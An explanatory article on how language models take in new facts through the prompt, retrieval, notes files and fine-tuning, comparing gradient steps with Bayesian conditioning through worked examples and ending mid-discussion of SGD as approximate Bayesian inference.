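# Gradient updates and Bayesian conditioning: how language models take in new knowledge through weights and through the prompt

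## Where a language model can hold a new fact

A large language model is a program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, up to a cut-off date, and people then use it to answer questions. If a company appoints a new director after that date, the model keeps giving the old director's name until someone corrects it. They can do this by adding the news to the prompt, which is the text the model reads before it answers, or by training the model further, which changes the numbers inside it, called weights.

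People call both of these learning, and both can lead to the right name, but they are different computations. We can judge both by Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that specifies how much a piece of evidence should change a belief.

### From text to a probability

Suppose that Harwick Pumps, an invented company, has replaced its director Martin Dole with Joan Pryce. A user types "The director of Harwick Pumps is" and waits. The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words; for simplicity, let each surname be one token. It converts the typed text into lists of numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic, and ends with one score z for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

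p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The result might be 0.70 for "Dole", 0.01 for "Pryce" and small probabilities for everything else (all the figures for Harwick are made up). The surrounding software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole passage.

The model calculates its predictions from its weights and its context. The weights, or parameters, are numbers set during training that determine how the model turns any input into predictions; a large model has billions of them. They supply English grammar, the general idea of a director and, from old news articles, the link between Harwick and Dole. The context, or prompt, is the text the model reads before it answers, including any text that other software has added. It supplies information specific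 to the occasion. Raising the 0.01 probability for Pryce requires changing either the weights or the context.

Developers normally don't change a model's weights once it is in service. In an example from Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a user praises the model during a chat, and the praise has no effect on the weights. One reason for keeping the weights fixed is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge or skill when a network trains on new data. Another is abuse, since a hostile user could easily corrupt a model that updated on every user's feedback. Gabe Goodhart, chief architect of AI open innovation at IBM, adds a commercial reason: "If it worked yesterday, it should work today." A model that changed separately for each user would create security and consistency problems.

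Some vendors promise this stability. According to the newsletter article *Nothing Lasts Forever*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, documents its pinned model names as frozen snapshots, so a program that asks for one version never silently gets its successor. OpenAI can replace the model behind one of its tier names when it chooses, but no single conversation changes the model.

### The fact as text in the context

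The easiest way to correct the model is to type the new fact into the prompt: "Joan Pryce became director of Harwick Pumps in March." As the model reads, it computes and stores intermediate numbers for every token, called the key-value cache, and uses them to process later tokens. The sentence about Pryce therefore affects how the model answers a later question about the director, and it may now assign her a probability of 0.97 instead of 0.01. Such a change in the model's answers, caused by the context while the weights stay the same, is called in-context learning. According to Transformer, OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated it in 2020. Several companies now offer contexts of one to two million tokens, so a user could paste in all of Harwick's correspondence along with the sentence about Pryce.

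Users usually don't want to type the fact every time. In retrieval-augmented generation, which researchers at Meta introduced in 2020, a developer keeps documents in a database outside the model. A search program looks for passages relevant to each question and pastes them into the context, where the model reads them as it would read a typed sentence. Web search in ChatGPT or Gemini works this way. The answer depends on the search as well as on the model. If the search returns last year's annual report instead of the press release about Pryce, the model reads Dole's name and will probably repeat it.

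A notes file is a variant in which the model writes the stored text itself. At the end of a session it records "Harwick's director is now Joan Pryce", and the software around it inserts the file into the context of later sessions. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay on this technique, treats such memories as functionally the same as compaction, the summary that a model writes when its context is nearly full so that it can keep working. Like any summary, both can leave out something the model needs later. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, often undid an improvement after compaction because the summary had left out the reason for it.

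A model can also bring up stored notes when they are irrelevant. *Prosaic Continual Learning* reports that Kimi K2.5 kept mentioning an irrelevant note about apples, while Claude ignored it. Another essay, *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, describes Claude's memory system connecting a question about fruit flies to the user's job search. These are anecdotes and may concern different versions of Claude, but they show that storing a note and using it sensibly are separate problems.

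### The fact as training text

The other route is fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on new data with gradient updates. A developer collects text that contains the news, such as "In March Joan Pryce succeeded Martin Dole as director of Harwick Pumps", and trains the model on it.

Log loss measures how badly the model predicted the training text. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gave "Pryce" a probability of 0.01, the loss on that token is 4.6. If it gave 0.50, the loss would be 0.69.

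A gradient step is one small change of the weights in the direction that makes the training text more probable, and so lowers the loss. The gradient says, for each weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight increased a little, and the step moves the weight the opposite way:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

With a weight of 0.30, a gradient of −2 and a learning rate of 0.01, the new weight is 0.32.

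The learning rate sets the size of the step. At 0.1 instead of 0.01, the same gradient would move the same weight from 0.30 to 0.50.

Training software applies such a step to all the trainable weights at once and repeats it over many passages. If the training works, the model answers "Pryce" when asked "Who is the director of Harwick Pumps?", with nothing about her in the prompt. A model often learns a fact poorly from one sentence, so developers tend to surround the fact with more text. Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology, whose work Inc. Russia describes, invented elections, disasters and sporting results for the years 2030 to 2035, so that no model could already have been trained on them. Their method, Synapse, uses a second language model to write news articles, questions, and examples of right and wrong answers about each event, then trains the first model on all of it.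 Llama 3.1 reached 73.67% accuracy on questions about the events, compared with 63.32% for one of the best competing methods. The trained models were sometimes worse at exact figures, such as the wind speed of an imaginary hurricane, and an ordinary database search did better on those.

Fine-tuning with a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter takes fewer computing resources than training all of a model's weights. The adapter is a small set of added weights that a developer trains while the original weights stay fixed. Where the model has a large table of weights W, the adapter adds the product of two thin tables, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they hold 65,536 numbers, and only those receive gradient steps. Transformer likens the adapter to a sticky note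 in a cookbook, which is good for a small amendment but not for turning the book into a motorcycle repair manual. The news about Pryce is a small amendment, so an adapter should suit it.

The typed sentence is lost when the conversation ends. A new conversation starts with an empty context and the old weights, so the probability of "Dole" returns to 0.70. The database entry and the notes file remain as text, but they affect an answer only when software places them in the context again. Fine-tuned weights carry the change into every user's conversations that run on them, until someone trains them again or restores an earlier copy. A LoRA adapter remains as a separate file and takes effect wherever the server loads it.

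In their survey *Continual Learning in Transition*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers long treated the weights as the main place where a system keeps what it has learned. They also count memory stores, skill libraries and interaction rules around the model as places of learning. By this definition, a company that updates its system's notes file has taught the system something, even though the model has not changed.

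### Prior, likelihood, posterior

Hou and colleagues also mention a Bayesian view, in which the conclusion drawn from earlier data becomes the starting point for interpreting new data. Suppose a person, rather than a model, follows Harwick from a distance and considers two hypotheses, that Dole is still director and that Pryce is. Then a trade newsletter reports that Pryce has the post.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of the report | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
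|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dole is still director | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.019 | 0.39 |
| Pryce is director | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.030 | 0.61 |

The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence arrives, which is 0.05 for the hypothesis that Pryce is director. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. If Pryce is director, the newsletter had a 0.60 chance of printing the item; if Dole is, it had only a 0.02 chance of printing it by mistake. Bayesian conditioning calculates the posterior, the probability after the evidence, by multiplying each prior by its likelihood and rescaling so that the results sum to one. This raises the probability that Pryce is director from 0.05 to 0.030 / (0.030 + 0.019), or 0.61.

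The posterior predictive is the probability of the next observation, averaged over the hypotheses and weighted by their posterior probabilities. If Pryce will sign the next annual report with probability 0.9 if she is director and 0.1 if she is not, the chance of seeing her signature is 0.61 × 0.9 + 0.39 × 0.1, or about 0.59.

For a language model, the hypotheses could be possible settings of the weights or states of the world, such as who runs Harwick. In the first case, we ask whether a training method computes a posterior over weights. In the second, we ask whether the model's answers shift as a Bayesian's beliefs would. A method might do well on one test and badly on the other. A gradient step replaces one setting of the weights with a nearby one, without multiplying a prior by a likelihood.

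### The dispute over continual learning

Continual learning is the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills without losing earlier ones. In June 2025 Patel called its absence from language models a "huge huge problem". He argued that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context and learn from their own failures. He had seen models pick up his preferences in the middle of a session, only to lose them when it ended. He thought written instructions were no substitute for this kind of learning, and compared them to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one attempt and giving the next pupil a page of notes. He gave even odds that by 2032 models would learn white-collar work on the job as a person does.

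Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), agreed with Patel on the podcast that November, Transformer reports. One chapter of the episode is titled "SSI's model will learn from deployment". By contrast, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that the problem "is not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas went further and predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

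Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that there was "a good chance" Anthropic would solve continual learning within a year or two, but he doubted that much depended on it. He thought broad training together with in-context learning "may just be enough" for the very powerful systems he expects. Patel suggested that programming is a special case because the code is a written record of the job, and he did not know how many other jobs have one. Amodei thought the example supported his own view, because a programmer may need six months to get to know a company's code, whereas a model can get what it needs by reading the code into its context.

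Amodei named longer contexts as one way to solve continual learning, and he regards them as an engineering problem. This solution would leave the weights unchanged. The two men therefore differ about the route as well as the date, and a forecast that continual learning "gets solved" can come true without any gradient updates after release.

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), Patel rejects the idea of fitting six months of work into the context. He argues that a cache that grows with every user and every lesson does not scale, and that people seem to generalise partly because they compress what they learn. In the earlier *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he argued that it makes little sense for laboratories to pay for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or Excel if a model that learns like a person is close. That inference is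 weak, since a company that expects a breakthrough in two years still has products to sell before then. The argument about compression is stronger, but it applies far more to skills and habits of judgement than to a fact such as a director's name, which fits in a single sentence.

Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, disagrees with the pessimists for a different reason. In an interview with Sequoia Capital, he called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" by changes to the training algorithm. If he is right, one of the main reasons for freezing the weights no longer applies.

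Where a model holds new facts also matters for safety. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, an essay of August 2026, Patel notes that safety checks before release assume the model won't change afterwards, and asks how useful they are if the weights change every day. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), the abstract of a conference keynote, raises the same problem for current evaluation and alignment methods, many of which assume a single static model.

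*Coasean economics of agent swarms* (2026) describes continual learning in current products as "entirely explicit", meaning that it consists of text files that software feeds into the context. Speculation about a different approach centres on Sutskever's company, SSI. When Nvidia invested in it in July 2026, Sutskever said it was working on neglected aspects of how the human brain functions, according to The Insider. On 26 August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* described a forthcoming model that would update its weights while reading a document. The Chinese outlet 机器之心 covered the same speculation that day and traced part of it to the commentator Andrew Curran, who had heard of a breakthrough in continual learning at a laboratory outside the top tier and called this an unverified rumour. Both reports rely on an investor's remarks and on social media posts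 that did not name the company.

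## What Bayes' rule does to a belief and what a gradient step does instead

A model that updated its weights while reading a document would need a rule for turning the text into new numbers. Developers normally use the gradient step. Bayes' rule also turns evidence into new numbers, but those numbers are the probabilities of hypotheses, and it changes all of them together. The two updates are:

Bayesian conditioning: p(h | x) ∝ p(x | h) p(h), for every hypothesis h

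Gradient step: θ ← θ + η ∇log p(x | θ), for one setting θ of the weights

Here x is the evidence, such as a newsletter item or the toss of a coin. In the upper line, p(h) is the prior, p(x | h) is the likelihood, and ∝ ("proportional to") stands for the rescaling at the end. In the lower line, θ is all the model's weights and η is the learning rate. The sign is plus because ∇log p(x | θ) gives the slopes of the log probability, which rises when the log loss falls.

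Both lines contain the probability of the evidence, but they use it differently. Conditioning compares it across hypotheses, so it requires the probability of the newsletter item if Dole is still director as well as the probability if Pryce is. A gradient step uses only the slope at the model's current weights.

After "The director of Harwick Pumps is", the model gives "Pryce" a probability of 0.01 and "Dole" 0.70. We assume for simplicity that training can change the final scores directly. The log probability of "Pryce" has a slope of 1 − p with respect to the score of "Pryce" and −p with respect to the score of every other token, where p is that token's current probability. With a learning rate of 1, a step on a text that continues with "Pryce" raises the score of "Pryce" by 0.99 and lowers the score of "Dole" by 0.70. After the softmax, their probabilities are about 0.04 and 0.52. The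 observer who read the trade newsletter went from 0.05 to 0.61 because the newsletter rarely printed such an item by mistake. The gradient calculation doesn't use the newsletter's error rate, so a hoax with the same wording would produce the same step.

### Beliefs about weights and beliefs about the world

For simple models, a program can calculate the posterior over weights exactly. The course notes *Continual Learning* work through a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs plus bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise. If the prior over the weights is Gaussian, so is the posterior, and the program can store it as an average for each weight and a table of how the uncertainties in each pair of weights are related. Processing the data one point at a time gives the same posterior as processing it all at once.

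That approach fails for large networks because their exact posterior has no simple formula, and even a Gaussian approximation for a model with 8 billion weights would need a covariance matrix with 8 billion rows and columns. Ordinary training therefore keeps a single setting of the weights. Some researchers argue that noise in training makes that setting resemble a random draw from a posterior, but no single gradient step computes a posterior.

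Even an exact posterior over weights would be a belief about which settings predict text well, and it could differ from a sensible belief about Harwick. Suppose only three settings are possible. With setting A, the model predicts that texts will name Dole, and it answers "Dole" when asked who the director is. With setting B, it predicts that they will name Pryce and answers "Pryce". With setting C, it predicts that newsletters will print rumours about Pryce, but it still answers "Dole".

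| Setting | Prior | Probability of the report | Posterior | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.23 | Dole |
| B | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.38 | Pryce |
| C | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.38 | Dole |

Conditioning on the report raises the probability of another report like it from 0.08 to 0.47. The probability of the answer "Pryce" rises only from 0.05 to 0.38, because the report is just as likely under setting C, which doesn't make Pryce the director. Even exact conditioning over these settings could therefore leave a model that usually answers "Dole".

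Conversely, a model with fixed weights has no distribution over weights, but it might still change its answers in response to the text in its context the way a careful reader would revise their beliefs about Harwick.

### Four tosses of a coin

A coin is a good place to compare the two updates, since we can calculate everything. It lands heads with an unknown probability q. A Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior treats every value of q between 0 and 1 as equally probable. After k heads in n tosses, the likelihood of a given q is q^k (1 − q)^(n−k), and the average of q under the posterior is

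p = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

This is the posterior predictive, the probability of heads on the next toss. The sequences HHTT and TTHH both give 3/6, or 0.5, because the formula uses only the counts of heads and tails.

The gradient learner has one weight, θ, and predicts heads with probability σ(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)). The log probability of a toss has slope x − p, where x is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. With θ = 0 at the start and a learning rate of 1, the first head raises θ to 0.5 and the prediction to 0.62. The whole sequence goes like this:

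| Learner and order | Start | Toss 1 | Toss 2 | Toss 3 | Toss 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, HHTT | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Bayesian, TTHH | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Gradient, HHTT | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Gradient, TTHH | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.59 |

The gradient learner's predicted probability of heads ends at 0.41 or 0.59, depending on the order of the same four tosses. The worse the current θ predicts a toss, the larger the step. If the two heads come first, they raise θ by 0.50 and 0.38, which brings the prediction to 0.71. The first tail then lowers θ by 0.71 and the second by 0.54, so the final prediction is 0.41, closer to the result of the later tosses.

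A smaller learning rate nearly removes this effect. At a rate of 0.1, the two orders end at 0.499 and 0.501. But at that rate, four heads in a row raise the learner's estimate only to 0.55, whereas the Bayesian's reaches 0.83.

The Bayesian gets the same answer for both orders because the tosses are exchangeable, meaning their joint probability does not depend on their order. If q is the chance of heads, HHTT and TTHH both have probability q²(1 − q)². If the coin were slowly bending, the tosses would no longer be exchangeable, and a Bayesian who knew this would give recent ones more weight too. *Continual Learning* includes a version of the linear model in which the true weights drift at random, so each update begins by increasing the uncertainty, and old observations gradually lose influence. Giving recent data more weight can therefore be sound if the weighting matches how fast the world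 changes, but a learning rate chosen for other reasons would match it only by chance.

Companies replace their directors, so a belief about Harwick's director should depend on the order of events there, but not on the order in which someone reads about them. A Bayesian who reads the March press release about Pryce and then last year's annual report, which names Dole, sees from the dates that the press release is newer. Reading them the other way round leads to the same belief, because conditioning on two pieces of evidence multiplies the same numbers in either order. Gradient training on the annual report makes "Dole" more probable in that text, and if the report comes last, its effect is the most recent. A large model might learn to use the dates, but the gradient rule itself has no step that does so.

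### The evidence behind a probability

Two people can both give heads a probability of 0.5 and respond very differently to the next toss. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares a person who has seen one head in two tosses with one who has seen twenty in forty. With a uniform prior, both predict 0.5. One more head raises the first person's estimate to 3/5, or 0.60, and the second's to 22/43, or 0.512.

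Li and colleagues call the current prediction the content of a belief. Its evidence weight is the number of new observations it is worth when new evidence arrives, which for these two people is two and forty. (Here "weight" has nothing to do with the numbers inside a network.)

A gradient learner that predicts 0.5 has θ = 0, however many tosses it has seen. One more head moves its prediction to 0.62 regardless of that number, because θ stores the prediction but not the count of tosses behind it.

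A language model has billions of weights, so training on the sentence "twenty heads in forty tosses" might store the count somewhere, and the model might use it when it later reads about more tosses. Whether this happens has to be tested. Li and colleagues measured evidence weight for beliefs that models form from their context, and left fine-tuning for future work. They propose fine-tuning two models to the same prediction, one on examples that resemble evidence and the other directly on the target probability, and then showing both the same contradicting evidence. If the models' predictions changed at different rates, the weights would have kept some record of the amount of training data as well as its content.

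The missing count also helps explain catastrophic forgetting. When a Bayesian moves on to new data, the old posterior becomes the new prior, so a belief based on a thousand observations changes little after one contrary observation. *Continual Learning* notes that exact Bayesian updating would produce no forgetting, because the current prior carries all the past evidence. A gradient step on new data doesn't account for how sharply the loss on the old data would rise, so it can move a weight as far as the learning rate allows, even when something the model learned earlier depends heavily on that weight.

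### Step size and repeated passes

Bayes' rule has no learning rate, because the prior and the likelihoods determine how far the belief moves. After one head, the gradient learner moves from 0.5 to 0.51 with a learning rate of 0.1, to 0.62 with a rate of 1, and to 0.92 with a rate of 5. The toss itself gives no reason to prefer one of these rates. Developers choose a rate by training with several values and comparing the results, so the rate reflects what works for a whole training run and is a poor guide to how convincing any one document is.

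Developers also tend to train on the same text several times. Suppose the coin has landed heads once. The Bayesian gives heads a probability of 0.67 on the next toss, and considering the first toss again doesn't change that. A gradient learner that takes ten steps on the first toss, at a learning rate of 1, reaches 0.91, and its prediction approaches 1 as it takes more steps.

A Bayesian learns nothing from a second look at the same toss. She already knows it landed heads, so the probability that it did is 1 under every hypothesis, and multiplying each hypothesis's probability by 1 changes nothing. Ten separate tosses that all landed heads would raise her probability of heads to 11/12, or about 0.92. The gradient learner ends with the same estimate whether it has seen ten separate heads or the same one ten times.

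### A document and the claim it makes

With a coin, the observation is the same kind of thing as the prediction. A document is further removed from the world. Suppose a post on an internet forum claims that Harwick will close one of its factories. A reader gave this a probability of 0.1 beforehand. She thinks a post like this would appear with probability 0.3 if the closure were coming and 0.2 if it weren't, because people on the forum spread rumours freely. Conditioning gives

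0.1 × 0.3 / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.03 / 0.21 ≈ 0.143

The post raises her probability only slightly. The update depends on the ratio of 0.3 to 0.2. The post's exact wording may have been very improbable whether or not the claim is true, but if it is one and a half times as probable when the claim is true, the result is the same. If the forum produced such posts equally often either way, she would stay at 0.1.

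A gradient step on the post makes the post more probable by raising the probability of each word given the words before it, including "close" after "Harwick will". The words that the model predicted worst produce the largest gradients at its output scores, whether the cause was important news, a false claim or a misspelling. Training on the post doesn't require an estimate of how often the forum is wrong.

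Rereading the post should leave the reader's belief at 0.143. If she mistakenly multiplied by the likelihoods again, she would get 0.20, and after ten readings she would reach 0.87 from a single rumour. Copies on other websites add little if they all go back to the same author, whereas an independent report from a factory manager would call for a separate update. Gradient training on ten copies takes a step for each, and the formula has no term for whether a text is a copy or an independent report.

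Estimating likelihoods also requires background knowledge. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an old puzzle about ravens. If every raven seen so far has been black and the only unseen object in the world turns out to be a green apple, we can be certain that all ravens are black. With billions of objects still unseen, the same apple is almost no evidence for that conclusion. Two people can therefore rationally draw different conclusions from the same observation because they disagree about how many objects remain unseen.

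Hase and colleagues study model editing, in which a developer changes a model's weights to replace one of its answers with another. A typical request pairs the input "The Space Needle is in" with the output "London". It comes with no source, supporting evidence or conversation to help interpret it. To condition on such a request, a Bayesian would first have to decide how probable the request would be if the Space Needle were really in London. Hase and colleagues also doubt that a little fine-tuning on such pairs would trigger any belief-revision process the model had learned from its training text. The fine-tuning changes an output, but it may bypass whatever process the model uses to evaluate claims it reads.

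Much fine-tuning, however, is meant to make a model repeat a conclusion that people have already reached by weighing the evidence. Harwick's own staff know that Pryce is the director, so a rule that moved the model from 0.1 to 0.143 would be useless to them, and it makes sense to train several times on many rewritten versions of one press release. This becomes dangerous when a program feeds whatever it collects into training and nobody weighs the evidence first.

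### Why conditioning is the standard

These differences count against gradient steps only if conditioning is the right way to revise beliefs. Hase and colleagues call Bayesian theory the most widely accepted standard for belief revision, and say the usual argument for it is about prediction games, such as betting on future events. The sharpest form of the argument uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

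Consider the reader of the forum again. By her own figures, the post has a 0.21 chance of appearing, and if it appears, the closure has a probability of 0.143. But suppose she plans to jump to 0.5 on reading it. A bookmaker who knows her plan can offer her three bets, each at a price that she considers fair at the time:

1. Before the post, he pays her £14.29. In return she will pay him £100 if the post appears and the factory closes. If no post appears, she returns his money and the bet is off.
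2. Also before the post, he sells her a ticket for £7.50 that pays £35.71 if the post appears.
3. If the post appears, he sells her a ticket for £50 that pays £100 if the factory closes.

If no post appears, she loses the £7.50. If one does appear, the two payments of £100 cancel out, whatever happens to the factory. She has received £14.29 and £35.71 and paid £7.50 and £50, so she loses £7.50 again. If she had planned to move to 0.143, she would have paid only £14.29 for the last ticket, and the bets would not have guaranteed a loss. If she planned to stop below 0.143, the bookmaker could reverse the bets.

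The argument assumes that she takes every bet she thinks is fair and that the bookmaker knows how she will respond to the post. He can't exploit someone who has no settled plan. One could also object that losing money is a practical failure and is little evidence of whether a belief is reasonable.

The accuracy argument does not depend on money. It scores a probability by how close it comes to the truth, for example with log loss, where lower is better. Before the post appears, our reader can work out what score to expect from each plan. If the post appears, her expected loss is 0.693 if she planned to say 0.5, 0.419 if she planned to ignore the post and stay at 0.1, and 0.410, the lowest possible, if she planned to condition and say 0.143. Conditioning also gives the best expected score under every other strictly proper scoring rule, meaning any rule under which people expect their best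 score only when they report exactly the probability they hold.

Both arguments rely on her own prior and likelihoods to evaluate her plan. If those are inaccurate, conditioning can move her further from the truth. For example, if such forum posts were actually more common when no closure was planned, she should have lowered her probability instead of raising it. The arguments also assume she can list in advance what she might learn and do all the calculations. They give her a reason not to treat the jump to 0.5 as a sound response to a weak rumour. Fitting a model to text is a different job, so they don't give a developer a reason to stop using gradient steps for it.

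### Where the two updates coincide

In some cases a gradient method and Bayes' rule give exactly the same numbers. After n tosses of the coin, one more toss changes the Bayesian's prediction as follows:

p ← p + (x − p) / (n + 3)

After each toss, the gradient learner adds the slope, x − p, to θ at full size. The Bayesian adds only a fraction of x − p to the probability p, and that fraction shrinks from 1/3 for the first toss to 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6 for the next three. This shrinking makes the order of the tosses irrelevant. If the fraction stayed at 1/3, HHTT would end at 0.35 and TTHH at 0.65. The shrinking fraction also keeps track of how much evidence the Bayesian has seen, because the number of tosses can be calculated from it.

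Le Priol, Scieur and colleagues (2021) derive this result in *Convergence Rates for the MAP of an Exponential Family* for a wide class of probability distributions, including the Gaussian and the coin. The estimate moves by the difference between the observation and the current mean, divided by n₀ + n, where n₀ is the number of imaginary observations the prior counts as and n is the number of real ones, including the new one. A uniform prior for the coin counts as two imaginary flips, one head and one tail, and these plus the new flip make the 3 in the earlier n + 3. They identify the update as mirror descent, a family of methods that calculate the slope in one set of coordinates and take the step in another.

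A gradient step can also adjust the belief instead of the prediction. *Bayesian Online Natural Gradient (BONG)* (Jones, Chang and Murphy, 2024) describes a belief by a few parameters of its own and updates them with one natural gradient step of size 1. A natural gradient rescales the slopes according to how much a change in each parameter alters the distribution. For the coin, the belief has two parameters, a running sum of heads and a count of tosses, which start at 1 and 2 for a uniform prior. Each step adds 1 to the count, and adds 1 to the sum if the toss is heads, exactly as Bayes' rule does. Jones and colleagues prove this match for conjugate models, in which the posterior keeps the same mathematical form as the prior. Neural networks do not meet that condition, so for them the method only approximates conditioning.

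A third coincidence needs no special form, only a list of hypotheses with an explicit probability wᵢ for each. Kivinen and Warmuth (1997), in *Exponentiated Gradient versus Gradient Descent for Linear Predictors*, introduced a method that multiplies where gradient descent adds:

wᵢ ← wᵢ exp(−η gᵢ) / Σⱼ wⱼ exp(−η gⱼ)

Here gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to wᵢ. If the loss is the average of the hypotheses' log losses, weighted by each hypothesis's probability, then gᵢ is −log p(x | hᵢ). With η = 1, the factor exp(−gᵢ) is the likelihood p(x | hᵢ), so the formula multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales, which is Bayes' rule.

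In the Harwick example, the newsletter item has a probability of 0.02 if Dole is director and 0.60 if Pryce is, so the log losses for the two hypotheses are 3.91 and 0.51. Starting from 0.95 for Dole and 0.05 for Pryce, a step with η = 1 raises Pryce to 0.61, as before. A step with η = 0.5 raises her only to 0.22, while one with η = 2 raises her to 0.98, the same result as counting the newsletter twice. So this formula does include a step size, but it agrees with conditioning only when η = 1.

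van der Hoeven, van Erven and Kotłowski (2018), in *The Many Faces of Exponential Weights in Online Learning*, treat exponentiated gradient as a special case of exponential weights, a general method that lowers the probability of each option according to its loss. They too identify log loss with a learning rate of 1 as the Bayesian case. Khan (2025), in *Adaptive Bayesian Intelligence*, likewise lists conjugate Bayesian updating as a case in which the learning rate is 1. *Adaptive Bayes exactly tracks information over intrinsic time* (2026) describes exponential weights as a mirror-descent step as well as a Bayesian update.

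The match depends on the choice of loss and of coordinates. Suppose a program stores a score for each hypothesis, turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax, and measures the log loss of the hypotheses' averaged prediction, which is closer to how a language model trains. *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers* (2026) proves that the slopes then point from the current probabilities to the posterior. For Pryce the difference is 0.61 − 0.05, or 0.56. Adding this to her probability would give the posterior in one step. Ordinary gradient descent instead adds it to her score and subtracts it from Dole's, which raises her probability only to 0.14. Exponentiated gradient on this loss overshoots, taking her probability above 0.999.

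In the Harwick example, one hypothesis is true and we want to know which, but in other problems every observation comes from a blend of sources and we want to know how much each source contributes. For such a blend, *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) proves that one mirror-descent step from equal proportions gives a first-order approximation of the Bayesian average. The approximation is best when the evidence is weak and gets less accurate as evidence accumulates.

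Ordinary gradient descent on the weights is the more relevant case for a language model. van der Hoeven and colleagues prove that it matches the exponential weights algorithm with a Gaussian belief about the weights, provided that each loss is replaced by a straight line with the same slope at the current weights. The centre of the Gaussian then moves exactly as gradient descent moves the weights. Its spread never changes, because a straight line lacks the curvature that shows how tightly an observation constrains a weight.

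A Bayesian's uncertainty, the spread of the belief, would shrink with each measurement. If the unknown is a single number, and the prior and each measurement are equally uncertain, the first measurement moves the estimate halfway to the measured value, the second a third of the way and the third a quarter. Gradient descent with a fixed learning rate corresponds to a learner who is as uncertain after a million measurements as before the first. In the theorem, the prior's spread and the learning rate affect the weights only through their product, so choosing a learning rate amounts to choosing how uncertain to remain.

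In *The Bayesian Learning Rule*, Khan and Rue (2021) derive gradient descent from Bayesian principles. They start by describing the posterior as the distribution that best balances predicting the data well on average against staying close to the prior. They then allow only Gaussians with a fixed spread and search for the best centre, which gives gradient descent on the loss averaged over the Gaussian. Replacing that average with the loss at the centre gives ordinary gradient descent, and they say this replacement makes non-Bayesian solutions "crude approximations of Bayesian ones". They derive Newton's method, Adam and many other algorithms in a similar way, but they do not claim that these algorithms work well because of their Bayesian derivation.

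## Whether gradient training approximates Bayesian inference after all

A single gradient step does not apply Bayes' rule, but a full training run of many steps might come closer. Some researchers argue that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, approximates Bayesian inference if it runs for long enough with the right settings. SGD calculates each gradient on a small random batch of the training data. The gradient varies slightly from batch to batch, so with a constant learning rate the weights keep moving around a good set of values. These researchers argue that the weights visit each region about as often as its posterior probability would suggest.

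### Langevin sampling

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics is a method designed to behave this way. It adds artificial noise to every step. *BayesDLL* (2023), which describes a software library for Bayesian deep learning, gives the update as

θ ← θ + (η/2) ∇[log p(θ) + (N/S) log p(B | θ)] + √η ε

Here p(θ) is the prior over the weights, and B is a batch of S of the N examples. The factor N/S scales the batch up to represent the whole dataset, and ε is a new draw from a normal distribution at each step. The gradient moves the weights towards values that fit the prior and the data, and the noise pushes them away again. The software discards the early steps, and the weights at later steps are approximately draws from the posterior.

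For the coin with a uniform prior, the slope inside this formula is (k + 1) − (n + 2)p after k heads in n tosses, where p is the predicted probability of heads. After one head in two tosses that is 2 − 4p, and after twenty in forty it is 21 − 42p. Both slopes are zero at p = 0.5, so a learner without noise would stop there. Noise keeps moving p away from 0.5, but the pull back is about ten times as strong after forty tosses as after two. The standard deviation of p is about 0.22 after two tosses and 0.08 after forty. The amount of evidence therefore affects how much the weights vary under Langevin sampling, though it can't be read from the value of θ at any one moment.

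To use this, a developer has to save many settings of the weights and average their predictions. *BayesDLL* notes that a Langevin step takes about as much computation as an ordinary one, but that storing the samples becomes a problem for large networks. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a hundred samples would fill 1.6 terabytes, and the developer would have to run every question through all hundred.

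### Ordinary training as a sampler

*Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) leaves out the artificial noise and relies on the noise from the random batches. It describes SGD with a constant learning rate as first moving toward a minimum of the loss and then bouncing around it. The bouncing eventually follows a fixed pattern, called the stationary distribution, and a developer can tune its width.

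With a single weight, the calculation is short. Let A be the curvature of the average loss at its minimum, and C the variance of the gradient from one training example to the next. With learning rate η and batches of S examples, the weight ends up with a bell-shaped distribution of variance ηC / (2SA). The posterior after N examples has variance 1 / (NA). The two are equal if

η = 2S / (NC)

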